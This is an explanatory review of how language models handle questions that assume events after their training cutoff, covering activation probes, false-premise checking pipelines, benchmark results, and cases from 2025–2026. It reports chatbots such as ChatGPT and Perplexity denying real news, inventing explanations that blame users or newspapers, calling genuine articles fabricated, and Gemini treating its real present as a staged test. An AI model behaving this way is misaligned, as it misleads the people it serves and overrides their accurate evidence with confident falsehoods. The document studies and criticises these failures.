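Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for a more specific signal in models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff. The questions covered 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies. The researchers used only questions about years after the cutoff, because most of the changed facts came up in questions about recent years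 and a probe could otherwise have done well just by detecting the year in the question.

In six models, the probe scored a changed fact above an unchanged one 80% to 93% of the time, where chance is 50%. Methods based on the model's confidence or on signs that its answer was correct did so only 49% to 56% of the time. A model can therefore be confident in an answer even when its activations indicate that the answer is probably out of date.

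A model can't have read about a change that happened after its training data ends, so the probe must be detecting something like a forecast. The activations may reflect how often a post changes hands, how long its holder has served, or whether a term is about to end. Some training data may also be newer than the cutoffs the researchers assumed. How often facts change explains only part of the result. In a simulation where a system could look up only 20% of its answers, the probe caught 63% of the stale facts, while a rule based on rates of change caught 49%.

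*Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six sets of entities, one after another, and found a signal of how recently the model had learned each one. A linear probe could tell entities from the earliest and latest stages apart with over 90% accuracy, even for entities not used to train the probe. It did worse on neighboring stages. Such a signal might help a model locate its own cutoff, but only if the model learned newer events later in training, and developers generally mix old and new text during pretraining.

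Neither signal can show whether the tenant is right. At best, the activations could show that the 30-day rule was likely to change, which would make the rule weaker evidence against the act. Elbadry and colleagues did not test their probe on laws, though it worked on kinds of facts that they had left out of its training. A developer would also have to connect the probe to something, such as a search tool, because a model's replies don't necessarily use all the information in its activations.

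### When the present looks staged

A model that takes the present to be close to its cutoff can mistake accurate news for a forecast, a story or a trick. In the best-known case, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, a day before its release. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. According to BusinessGhana, the model denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and pointed to details that it claimed were signs of fakery. Once he turned on search, the model accepted the date and apologized.

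The story rests on Karpathy's posts, but other users saw similar behavior in everyday work. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a forum post from the same week, describes an attempt to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI. The system prompt correctly gave the date as November 18, 2025, but the model's reasoning summaries treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" and GPT-5, which already existed, as an invention. In February 2026, a user of Gemini 3 Pro found that its reasoning still described real search results as simulated, although its final answers were mostly reasonable.

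Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a case in which even the training data should have helped the model recognize that a date had passed. In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked Google's image model Nano Banana for the key events of December 2024. The response treated that month as still in the future, although the model's documented cutoff was June 2025.

A plausible explanation is that a model trained on text written before 2025 has seen many imagined versions of November 2025, in predictions, fiction and made-up examples, but no reports of the real month. The newsletter case resembles van Adrichem and colleagues' finding, since the model had the right date in its prompt and still treated that date as being in the future. But nobody has shown that the same mechanism causes both.

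This suspicion also weakens the evidence a user's question provides. A model that treats the tenant's message as a made-up test has no reason to count it as evidence that the act exists.

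## Checking premises for falsehood, and the cost to true ones

Most systems for catching false premises ignore dates. They split a question into its premises, judge each one true or false, and reply accordingly. This method catches many false premises, but it also leads models to reject a large share of true ones, even on subjects their training data covers.

### Extract, check, reply

Kim and colleagues proposed this pipeline in 2021 and illustrated it with "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" A program first analyzes the question's grammar for triggers and derives the premise "Some linguist invented the lightbulb" from the word "which". A classifier then checks a Wikipedia page for support and finds none, so a template produces the reply that "there is insufficient evidence that any linguist invented the lightbulb".

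Simple rules extracted premises well. One of the researchers checked 162 premises that the program had produced from 53 questions and accepted 134. Most of the others were ungrammatical, and a few came from applying a rule too literally, as when "Bachelor's degree" produced the premise that Bachelor has a degree. When Yu and colleagues tested early models on their Reddit questions, the models found the premises moderately well but struggled to tell whether they were true.

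In newer versions, a language model does all three steps. One version that Wang and colleagues tested would treat the tenant's question about the Rent Notice Act like this:

1. The model lists the question's premises, one per line. The list might include "The Rent Notice Act is in force" and "The Rent Notice Act requires 90 days' notice".
2. The model receives each premise and must return one word, "true" or "false". It has no record of the act and can't answer "unknown", so it will probably return "false" for both.
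3. If any premise came back "false", the program instructs the model to correct the mistake and answer on the corrected basis. The tenant reads that there is no Rent Notice Act and that six weeks' notice is enough. If every premise had come back "true", the program would have told the model to answer directly.

This version can therefore produce only a direct answer or a rejection, while the 2021 template came closer to a flag.

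### Test questions that hide the cost

Kim and colleagues took their questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, each paired with a Wikipedia page. They estimated that about 21% of the unanswerable questions had a premise that the page did not support. About half of all the questions were unanswerable, so roughly 11% of the collection had such a premise. Yu and colleagues found false premises in less than 5% of the collection. The two groups used different samples and definitions, but if both estimates are about right, more than half of the unsupported premises were true.

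Later researchers collected questions whose premises were false. For CREPE, Yu and colleagues relied on the most upvoted comment under each Reddit question. If the comment pointed out a mistake, annotators wrote down the false premise and its correction. Two people labelled each question, and a third settled disagreements. Using the comments took less work than researching 8,400 questions from scratch, and the commenters who spotted the mistakes often knew the subject.

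In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) had twenty people write false-premise questions for a collection, FalseQA. The writers then changed each question as little as possible to make its premise true, so that a model could not pass by recognizing a style of question. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became a question about Bill Gates. FalseQA has 2,365 such pairs. About 8% of the false premises are events that never happened, as in "When did Zuckerberg start Google?"

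Models often had the knowledge to catch these mistakes but did not apply it. OpenAI's GPT-3 said that tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, but when asked whether tigers lay eggs, it said they don't. Further training helped. One model trained on FalseQA and some ordinary questions recognized 86.7% of the false-premise questions and objected to only 1.4% of the ordinary ones.

So a model can learn to catch obvious mistakes while still answering other questions nearly as well, but this result did not carry over well to harder subjects. Wang and colleagues applied the same method to the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, using the false-premise questions about cancer from Cancer-Myth. They had no answers for Cancer-Myth's true-premise questions, so they took their true-premise training examples from a general question set. The resulting model rejected every true-premise question about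 cancer, probably because it had learned to treat the topic itself as a sign of a false premise.

A test that leaves out true-premise questions can miss this kind of failure completely. In 2023, Najoung Kim, who had led the 2021 work, and three colleagues released (QA)², a set of 602 questions based on frequent search queries. Only half have questionable premises, so the set is well suited to measuring both errors. But *PreWoMe* (Han, Park and Lee, 2023), which introduced a variant of the pipeline, evaluated it only on the half with false premises, where a system that rejects every question can score very well.

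### A one-line premise check

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) measured how much checking for false premises hurts answers to questions with true ones. Its FreshQA collection has 600 questions. A quarter have false premises, and the rest have answers that change quickly, slowly or almost never. One false-premise question asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he did not play because of his vaccination status. The researchers planned to update the collection because a false premise can become true. For example, a question about how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse had a false premise when they wrote it, but the premise would become true if he remarried.

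They gave two OpenAI models Google search results along with each question. In some runs, they added the sentence "Please check if the question contains a valid premise before answering". The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct and free of factual errors.

| Model with search results | Valid premises | False premises | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.5% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
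| GPT-3.5 with premise check | 27.1% | 59.7% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 | 77.1% | 71.0% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4 with premise check | 74.2% | 77.4% | 75.0% |

The sentence made GPT-3.5 much better at catching false premises, but the model lost more than half of its correct answers to the other questions. GPT-4 lost far less. The strict grading gave no credit to an answer with even a minor error, so false rejection may not explain all of the losses. Still, the comparison suggests that a stronger model can check premises more selectively.

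FreshQA is also one of the few collections with many questions about events after the models' cutoffs. The published percentages imply that 31 of its false-premise questions concerned 2022 or later, while the training data for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 officially ended in 2021. Without search results, GPT-4 received credit for 3 of the 31 and GPT-3.5 for none. GPT-4 received credit for 16 with search results, and for 22 with both search results and the premise check.

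However, FreshQA can't show how often the check makes a model reject real news, because its valid questions often need new information to answer but don't assume that anything new has happened. For example, "Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently?" assumes only that the award exists, which a model trained years earlier would know.

### Better on false premises, worse on true ones

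In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published the most thorough comparison so far. They used CREPE, (QA)², Cancer-Myth and Syn-QA², a collection that researchers built by swapping names in known facts. One Syn-QA² question asks what year Anne Frank gave birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe. All four collections also include questions with true premises.

The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and four open-weight models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. They tried variants of the pipeline, plain instructions to look for errors, further training, a method that disables parts of a model's network, and automatic prompt tuning, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the replies from 1 to 5, and a comparison with three graduate students supported using it as a grader.

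On a false-premise question, a reply scores 1 if it ignores or reinforces the mistake and 5 if it clearly corrects it. On a true-premise question, a reply scores 1 if it claims the premise is false and 5 if it simply answers. The next table gives average scores, calculated from the published distributions, for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth without outside evidence. The last column weights these averages by the researchers' estimate that 13% of real questions have false premises.

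| Method | False-premise questions | True-premise questions | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Extract premises, check each, reply | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| *PreWoMe* variant of the pipeline | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 |
| Judge whether the question has any false premise, then reply | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| Prompt tuned on false-premise questions only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
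| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |

Almost everything that improved replies to false-premise questions worsened replies to true-premise ones. This held across models, collections and amounts of evidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that simply answering the question works best at a realistic rate of false premises.

Their figures allow a slightly more hopeful reading. The prompt tuned on both kinds of questions matched direct answering on the weighted average for Cancer-Myth, and it fully corrected 50% of the false premises, up from 29%. On CREPE it did worse than direct answering, scoring about 4.6 against 4.9. The trade-off may therefore depend partly on what developers train or tune their systems to do, since tuning only on false premises does not penalize a method for challenging true ones.

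### Rejecting what cannot be proved

To find out which step of the pipeline was failing, Wang and colleagues skipped the extraction. They gave the models ready-made lists of premises and asked only for a verdict of "true" or "false" on each. These are some of the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Collection | Help given to the model | False premises judged correctly | True premises judged correctly |
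|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | None | 93.0% | 32.8% |
| Cancer-Myth | Web search | 96.0% | 31.0% |
| Cancer-Myth | Web search and reasoning | 98.0% | 20.7% |
| Syn-QA² | None | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Syn-QA² | Web search | 93.7% | 76.3% |

A checker that called every premise false would get 100% in the column for false premises and 0% in the column for true ones. Gemini 3 Flash came fairly close to that on Cancer-Myth, and step-by-step reasoning made it reject even more true premises, whatever evidence it had. The other models did not do much better. None of them, including one specialized for medicine, accepted more than 42% of the true premises about cancer in any setting.

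Wang and colleagues attribute this to the checker's tendency to reject what it can't prove, which the test encourages by allowing only "true" or "false" as answers. But the Cancer-Myth figures probably exaggerate it. In one question, a person whose pregnant wife has breast cancer says her oncologist recommended ending the pregnancy, and asks about surrogacy agencies. The annotator recorded the premise that terminating a pregnancy "is recommended for breast cancer treatment". The checker saw this premise without the question, and although it may describe the advice this couple received, it is doubtful as a general rule. Premises in Syn-QA² come from a database of simple facts and depend much less on context, so the 76.3% there, which means the model rejected nearly one in four, is better evidence of how it treats a plainly true premise.

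### How often a rejection is right

Because most premises are true, even a moderate rate of false rejections produces more wrong rejections than right ones. Let *b* be the share of questions with a false premise, *s* the share of false premises that a checker rejects, and *f* the share of true premises that it rejects. The share of its rejections that are right is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose people ask 1,000 questions, of which 130 have a false premise. The table shows how Gemini 3 Flash would handle them if it performed as it did on Cancer-Myth with web search and reasoning, or as it did on Syn-QA² with web search.

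| | With Cancer-Myth accuracy | With Syn-QA² accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| False-premise questions rejected, of 130 | 127 | 122 |
| True-premise questions rejected, of 870 | 690 | 206 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 16% | 37% |

Both checkers catch more than 90% of false premises, but most of the premises they reject are true. For half of its rejections to be correct, a checker that catches 95% of false premises could reject no more than 14% of true ones. For 90% of its rejections to be correct, it could reject no more than 1.6% of true ones.

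This calculation is only a rough estimate because it combines accuracy per premise with a rate of false-premise questions from a different dataset. The 13% rate comes from 100 questions, and the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 21%. Over that range, the share of rejections that are correct would be 10% to 25% with the Cancer-Myth accuracy, and 26% to 51% with the Syn-QA² accuracy. Wang and colleagues also expect false premises to be more common in medicine and law, where people often know little about what they are asking.

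A checker is more likely to wrongly reject a question with several premises, because one wrong verdict is enough. The earlier question about Governor Ortiz and the Rent Notice Act has seven premises. If all seven were true and the checker's errors were independent, a checker with the Syn-QA² accuracy would accept every one only 15% of the time.

None of the four collections separates out post-cutoff premises. The CREPE questions, for instance, date from 2011 to 2019, so the models could have learned the relevant facts in training. A checker without search may have no information about a premise that concerns a post-cutoff event. It would then be as likely to reject a true premise as a false one, so if the 13% rate of false premises held for such questions, 87% of its rejections would be wrong.

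### A scale that rewards guessing

The 1-to-5 scale gives a model little reason to admit that it doesn't know. A flag scores 3 whether the premise turns out to be true or false. Let *p* be the probability that the premise is true. A direct answer scores 5 if it is true and 1 if it is false, for an average of

5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*.

A flag, which scores 3, beats a direct answer only when *p* is below 50%, meaning the premise is more likely false than true. But a rejection with a good explanation then does better than both, averaging 5 − 4*p*. A flag is therefore never the single best choice, even at 50%, where the model is most uncertain and all three replies tie.

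The scale works well for testing whether a model corrects known mistakes. It is less suitable for training a model to handle post-cutoff premises, since the model would learn to guess. Gemini 3 Flash rarely flagged anything to begin with. On Cancer-Myth, at most 3% of its replies to either kind of question scored 3, whichever method was used.

### A third verdict

One remedy is to add a third verdict, like the "insufficient" label in *LLMpedia*. In the project's articles by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checker found support for 68.4% of the claims and a contradiction for 1.2%, leaving 30.5% unproven. A checker that treated every unsupported claim as false would have labeled nearly 32% of the claims false, about 26 times the share that was contradicted.

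The third verdict needs some enforcement, because models tend to go back to treating evidence that doesn't mention a claim as if it contradicted the claim. The *LLMpedia* prompt includes the rule and three worked examples. In one, the claim is that a school opened in 1920, but the evidence mentions only that it is in Paris and offers art programs, so the correct verdict is "insufficient". A program then changes "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient" if their explanations contain phrases such as "does not mention". It changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

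A human annotator reviewed 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts and 88% of the "supported" ones, but only 82% of the "refuted" ones. Disagreements between people and the model about refutations were often over whether the evidence contradicted the claim or just didn't mention it.

With this change, the pipeline could label the tenant's premise "insufficient", provided that it doesn't treat the old 30-day rule as a contradiction. It would also need a reply for the new verdict, such as a flag followed by a conditional answer. The model would have no new information about the act, and many people with true premises would receive an unnecessary warning, but they would no longer receive a false correction.

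### Deciding when to check

Another remedy is to check only the questions that seem likely to have a problem. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) distinguishes between giving a wrong answer to a reasonable question and answering a question that has no direct answer, for example because a premise is false. Many systems are designed to prevent both failures by withholding low-confidence answers. Wagner calls this an implicitly closed-world rule because it treats weak support as grounds for rejection.

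Wagner tested whether confidence can detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions, using five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. One confidence score, based on the probabilities a model gave to the words of its answer, ranked correct answers above wrong ones 64% to 84% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same score ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones only 54% to 67% of the time. A linear probe on the model's activations at the end of the question did so 97% to 99% of the time.

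Much of that success came from the wording of the questions. The unanswerable ones were often philosophical, and a count of the words in each question ranked them correctly 87% of the time. CREPE is a fairer test because all its questions come from the same forum. There, the confidence score did little better than chance (50% to 58%), and the probe reached 69% to 73%. Asking the models directly whether a question's premises were sound gave 43% to 67%.

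The probe was still useful for deciding when to check. Wagner tested Llama-3.1-8B on 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE. When prompted only to answer, the model never explicitly challenged a false premise. When also prompted to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound questions. It once wrongly objected that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin "is not an antibiotic". Wagner then used the second prompt for only 35% of the questions, chosen either at random or by the probe. The last column below assumes, as before, that 13% of questions have a false premise.

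| Questions that get the checking prompt | False-premise questions challenged | Sound questions challenged | Share of challenges that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 57% | 16% |
| 35%, at random | 26% | 20% | 16% |
| 35%, chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 31% |

The probe nearly doubled the share of challenges that were right, but it missed more false premises, and most challenges would still be wrong in ordinary use. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar. The models sometimes challenged the right question but gave the wrong correction. When the checking prompt was applied to every question, an automatic comparison with CREPE's annotations confirmed a correct challenge for only 47% of the false-premise questions with Llama and 61% with Qwen.

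A post-cutoff premise doesn't fit neatly into either of Wagner's two kinds of failure. Someone who has read the September statutes can answer the tenant's question, but a model whose data ends in April can't. A probe might still react to the question. In a test with one small model, a probe trained on the general questions ranked questions about real countries above questions about invented ones 76% of the time, which suggests that it partly detects unfamiliar names. The name of a new law is also unfamiliar. If the probe does react to the Rent Notice Act, its score would be a good reason to search for the act or flag it, but not to prompt the model to find something wrong with the question.

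## True news rejected: the Maduro and Machado questions

Chatbots also reject true premises when nobody has told them to look for false ones. The two best-documented cases date from the first week of January 2026. In each, someone asked ChatGPT an ordinary "why" question about an event in Venezuelan politics, and it replied that the event had never happened.

### The morning of Maduro's capture

Early on Saturday, January 3, US forces attacked Venezuela, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him out of the country. Donald Trump announced the operation on social media hours later, and Fortune (2026) had published an Associated Press report on it by 8:35 a.m. Eastern time.

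Shortly before 9 a.m., Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces parts of Wired's account. Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, since most people use those, and Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers.

ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and added that Maduro was still in power. It then described real tensions between the two countries and suggested that the user had mistaken these for an invasion, perhaps because of sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. This version's training data ended in September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Without a search, the model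 had no information about the previous 15 months, including that morning.

Perplexity also rejected the question's premise, writing that no credible reporting supported it and that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Gemini presumably answered directly, since the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that neither fumbled the question.

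Perplexity also wrote that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". CJR criticizes the reply for dismissing the premise but calls it technically accurate because of that date. This is too generous, because the date applies only to Maduro's presidency. The reply's statement that the United States had not captured him was undated and false.

A denial can still mislead when it includes a date. "This hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff" conflates two claims, that the training data contains no such event and that the event did not happen. The sentence is literally true of any event after the cutoff, but a hurried reader will think the event never happened. "My training data ends before January 2026, so I can't tell whether this happened" is better because it makes clear that the model doesn't know.

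The word "invaded" in Wired's question was debatable. Some people would call the operation a raid, because the troops left with Maduro. A chatbot could have questioned that word and still confirmed the capture, but ChatGPT and Perplexity denied both the invasion and the capture.

A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the system used less computing power on the question and may have fallen back on old data. If the unlikely premise triggered the flag, the design has a weakness, because the system will put less effort into checking real news the more surprising it is.

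Two days later, a reporter got contradictory answers from ChatGPT in one set of questions. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) describes the test, in which Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all confirmed the event. The reporter first asked whether Trump had captured Maduro, which doesn't assume the capture happened. ChatGPT drew on news articles but presented them as speculation. The reporter then asked whether "Maduro's capture" was the beginning of a US takeover, and ChatGPT accepted the premise and replied "Not yet in the strict sense". When the reporter asked whether the operation was legal, ChatGPT called the event fictitious and claimed that Trump was not the sitting president.

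That last mistake probably had nothing to do with the cutoff. Republic World identifies the model as GPT-5.2, whose training data runs through August 2025 and so covers seven months of Trump's second term. The mistake looks more like the failure Hossain and colleagues measured, in which a model favors a former officeholder even though it has learned the successor's name.

### Why did Machado win the Nobel Prize?

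María Corina Machado leads Venezuela's democracy movement. On October 10, the Norwegian Nobel Committee (2025) awarded her the Peace Prize for promoting democratic rights and seeking a peaceful transition from dictatorship. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Chat* page lists the model's training cutoff as August 31, 2025, 40 days before the announcement.

In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (2026), the ethicist Brian Earp describes reading a New York Times article that mentioned Machado's prize and realizing that he didn't know why she had received it. He asked ChatGPT 5.2, which offered to clear up "a common point of confusion" and replied that she had not won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to its answer, she had won the Sakharov Prize in 2024 with Edmundo González Urrutia, and Earp's question probably arose because people loosely call that a "peace prize".

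Earp replied by pasting the newspaper's sentence, which said that Machado had dedicated her Nobel Peace Prize to Trump, who covets the award. The sentence, as Earp reproduces it, contains no date. ChatGPT called the passage "factually wrong" and repeated that Machado had won the Sakharov Prize, which the European Parliament awards. It wrote that the newspaper had either confused the two prizes or misstated the facts, and should publish a correction.

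By now Earp was wondering whether the newspaper and his own memory of the October headlines could both be wrong. He ran a Google search, found what looked like a relevant source and sent ChatGPT a screenshot. He had wanted a quick overview of a subject he knew little about. Someone who had not seen the headlines, or who trusted the chatbot more, might have stopped after the first reply.

ChatGPT first guessed that the user had confused the Nobel Peace Prize with the Sakharov Prize, which was an understandable guess because Machado had won the Sakharov. But she could also have won the Nobel after the model's training data ended in August, since the committee announces a peace prize almost every October.

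The newspaper sentence should have settled which explanation was better. Suppose that after Earp's first question, the two were equally likely. Suppose also that an article about Machado has a 50% chance of mentioning her Nobel Prize if she won one, and a 0.1% chance if she didn't. Seeing the sentence then makes the award 500 times as likely as the confusion. Of course, a user can make up a quotation. If there is a 1% chance of that when she didn't win, the ratio falls to

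0.5 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 45,

which still puts the probability that she won at about 98%. The numbers are invented, but they would have to be very different to justify telling a newspaper to correct itself.

### An older fact in place of the new one

Other users have published similar exchanges with ChatGPT. On November 5, 2025, abernathyroad, a newsletter writer, asked it what day the former US vice president Dick Cheney had died, a day after the New York Times reported the death. An OpEdNews contributor asked it to help tighten an article about reactions to the murders of the activist Charlie Kirk and the film director Rob Reiner. In April 2026, the blogger Abe Gurko was using it to edit a piece that mentioned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, published by In That Howling Infinite, reprints Gurko's account.

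| True premise | What ChatGPT asserted instead | How it accounted for the user's belief |
|---|---|---|
| US forces captured Maduro | Maduro is still in power | Sensational headlines, or sanctions mistaken for military action |
| Machado won the Nobel Peace Prize | She won the Sakharov Prize | People loosely call it a "peace prize" |
| Cheney has died | He is still living | Memes, satire or a misread obituary |
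| Mamdani is mayor of New York | Eric Adams is mayor | The user misunderstood something |
| Someone murdered Kirk | Kirk is alive | The article may be satire or speculative fiction |

In four of the five rows, ChatGPT gave an outdated fact. In the other, it said Machado won the 2024 Sakharov Prize, which is still true and doesn't conflict with the premise, since a person can win both prizes. An older fact can therefore displace a newer one without contradicting it, as long as it resembles what the user asked about.

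Chatbots also repeat outdated facts when the user's question doesn't assume a recent event. Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* reports on a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025. Those chatbots failed to find recent news, whereas in the exchanges above ChatGPT argued against news the user had supplied.

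The third column contains a second kind of mistake. Besides wrongly denying the event, ChatGPT added false claims about what the user had read or what a newspaper got wrong, and offered no evidence for them. For example, it told the user who asked about Cheney that "viral posts and memes" had announced the death, but identified none. Explaining the source of a mistake is helpful when the premise really is false, and models may have learned the habit from corrections of that kind.

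Explaining the premise away also makes it easier for the chatbot to dismiss the user's evidence. People who want to show that something happened usually point to a news report, and a chatbot that has already blamed misleading headlines can treat the report as another one. ChatGPT had already said that any report of Cheney's death was almost certainly satire or misinformation when the user answered its second denial with a link to the New York Times.

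### When the user brings evidence

The longest published argument of this kind is on the blog In That Howling Infinite. In April 2026, three months after Maduro's capture, the blogger was discussing American foreign policy with ChatGPT when it claimed that Maduro was still in charge. The blogger objected and listed news outlets and institutions that had covered the arrest. ChatGPT suggested that the list came from faulty search results or spoofed pages, and asked for a link to an actual article or its text.

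The author pasted in a BBC report. ChatGPT called it fabricated or corrupted, partly because the byline was missing spaces and the text included the word "ADVERTISEMENT", both of which are common in text copied from a web page. The author then pasted in an Associated Press report. ChatGPT wrote that the more authentic the article looked, "the more revealing the seams become", and asked for a working link rather than another excerpt. It dismissed a passage from Trump's State of the Union address as an exaggerated pastiche of his style. When the author posted the whole speech, ChatGPT objected that a single document seemed to confirm all the earlier claims.

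The BBC text was judged suspicious because it was untidy, and the Associated Press text because it was convincing. If an article counts as fake whether it looks wrong or right, the model can't use its appearance to tell whether it is real. Karpathy's Gemini 3 had also found signs of fakery in real articles.

ChatGPT's main argument was that the capture of a foreign president by the United States would have produced an enormous number of reports, and it could see none. This is the closed-world inference again, applied to a period after the training cutoff. It would work for a supposed capture in 2015, which thousands of articles in the training data would have mentioned, but the data can't include reports of a capture after the cutoff, however big the event.

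Some of ChatGPT's caution was reasonable. A user can fake a news article in seconds, and the United States rarely captures foreign presidents. One Slashdot commenter could not fault the chatbots, since people in the past would not have believed the news either. But these reasons only justify withholding a verdict or looking for confirmation. During the argument, ChatGPT wrote that a better first reply would have been to say that it was unaware of the event and that someone would need to verify it. In the same message, it then insisted that there was no credible evidence of an arrest.

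Surprise can't explain all of these denials, either. Cheney was 84, and somebody wins the Nobel Peace Prize nearly every year.

### What the transcripts establish

In these exchanges, the model seems to find no record of an event, fall back on an older fact, explain the user's belief as a mistake, and then judge new evidence by its first answer, though the replies show only part of this sequence.

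| Step | Observed in the replies | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| No record | ChatGPT denies real events from after its cutoff | It found nothing in its training and did not search, or ignored what it found |
| Older fact | It offers Maduro's presidency or the Sakharov Prize | The older fact made it more confident in the denial |
| Explanation | It blames headlines, memes or loose wording | It invented the explanation to fit the denial |
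| New evidence | It calls real articles wrong or fabricated | Its earlier denial made it judge them more harshly |

The last inference is plausible because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier statements. Once it has written that Machado never won the Nobel Prize, calling the newspaper wrong is consistent with that claim.

But a model can also reject true news that it hasn't already denied. In the OpEdNews case, the writer had only asked for editing suggestions, and ChatGPT called Kirk's murder a "fatal factual error" in the draft. A concession doesn't reliably stop the denials either. ChatGPT eventually admitted to Gurko that Mamdani was mayor, but when Gurko then showed it an edited version of an article about their argument, it warned that Adams was the mayor and that Gurko could not publish the piece.

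A better test would present the newspaper sentence about Machado in many fresh conversations, half after a denial and half without one. If ChatGPT called the sentence wrong equally often in both groups, the earlier denial would not explain why it rejected the evidence.

### Signs of improvement

Several people thought the problem had already eased or would ease. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about Wired's test and concluded that OpenAI had apparently patched this particular mistake. Slashdot commenters reported up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that afternoon. After the Cheney exchange, abernathyroad predicted that such mistakes would become rarer.

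These are impressions from a handful of attempts, and a correct answer doesn't show that anyone fixed the model. The Tow Center also got a correct answer from ChatGPT on January 5, because ChatGPT searched the web this time, but on the same day ChatGPT told Republic World's reporter that the capture was fictitious. Gurko's argument about Mamdani and the long argument about Maduro took place in April.

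Chatbots made the same mistake well before 2026. Futurism describes a Washington Post investigation from July 2024, when a gunman shot at Trump during a rally in Pennsylvania. Five hours after the shooting, ChatGPT called rumors of an assassination attempt misinformation. Meta's chatbot said it had no credible information about an attempt, which is closer to flagging a possible gap in its information.

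These accounts don't show how common false rejections are, because people write about the conversations that annoyed them. In the broadcasters' more systematic study, journalists from 22 organizations reviewed chatbots' answers to questions about the news, including why Justin Trudeau had resigned, and found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers. But that figure, as Popular Information reports it, combines outdated information with invented details and doesn't count false rejections separately.

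In That Howling Infinite describes asking ChatGPT in May 2026 whether it had changed its mind about Mamdani. ChatGPT said it had, and that it should not have denied so categorically that he was mayor. In its next reply it partly took this back, because it had no evidence for the opposite view either. Nearly five months after Mamdani took office, ChatGPT had moved from rejecting the claim that he was mayor to something like flagging it as unconfirmed.

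## Invented events accepted

A model can also make the opposite error and describe an event that never happened. Suppose someone asks, "Why did Port Ellery postpone its lantern parade in October 2026?" The town and the parade are fictional. A model that doesn't question the premise might build its reply like this:

1. The question asks for a reason, so the reply opens with one. Bad weather is a common reason to postpone a parade, so the model writes that forecasters had warned of strong winds.
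2. A postponed parade has an old date and a new one, so the model picks two Saturdays in October.
3. Postponements have consequences, so the model adds that food stalls lost a weekend's sales and that the organizers honored all tickets.

The reply is believable because its details are typical of parades and fit together. Unlike Machado's Nobel, which competed with the Sakharov Prize, the premise has no competitor in the model's training data. The model accepts that the parade happened, just as a listener accepts that a colleague who mentions their cat has one.

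### Whether it exists and where it happened

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models on 62,411 names of things that don't exist, about 25,000 of them events such as festivals, elections and accidents. They invented events by joining a common pattern from real names, such as "Battle for", to a rarer phrase, such as "Wagner". They then discarded every name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. In some questions they asked whether the thing exists, and in others they took its existence for granted and asked what it was, when it began or where it took place.

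The table shows how often five models failed to decline questions about a sample of invented events, works and places. Either a flag or a rejection counted as declining.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
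| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

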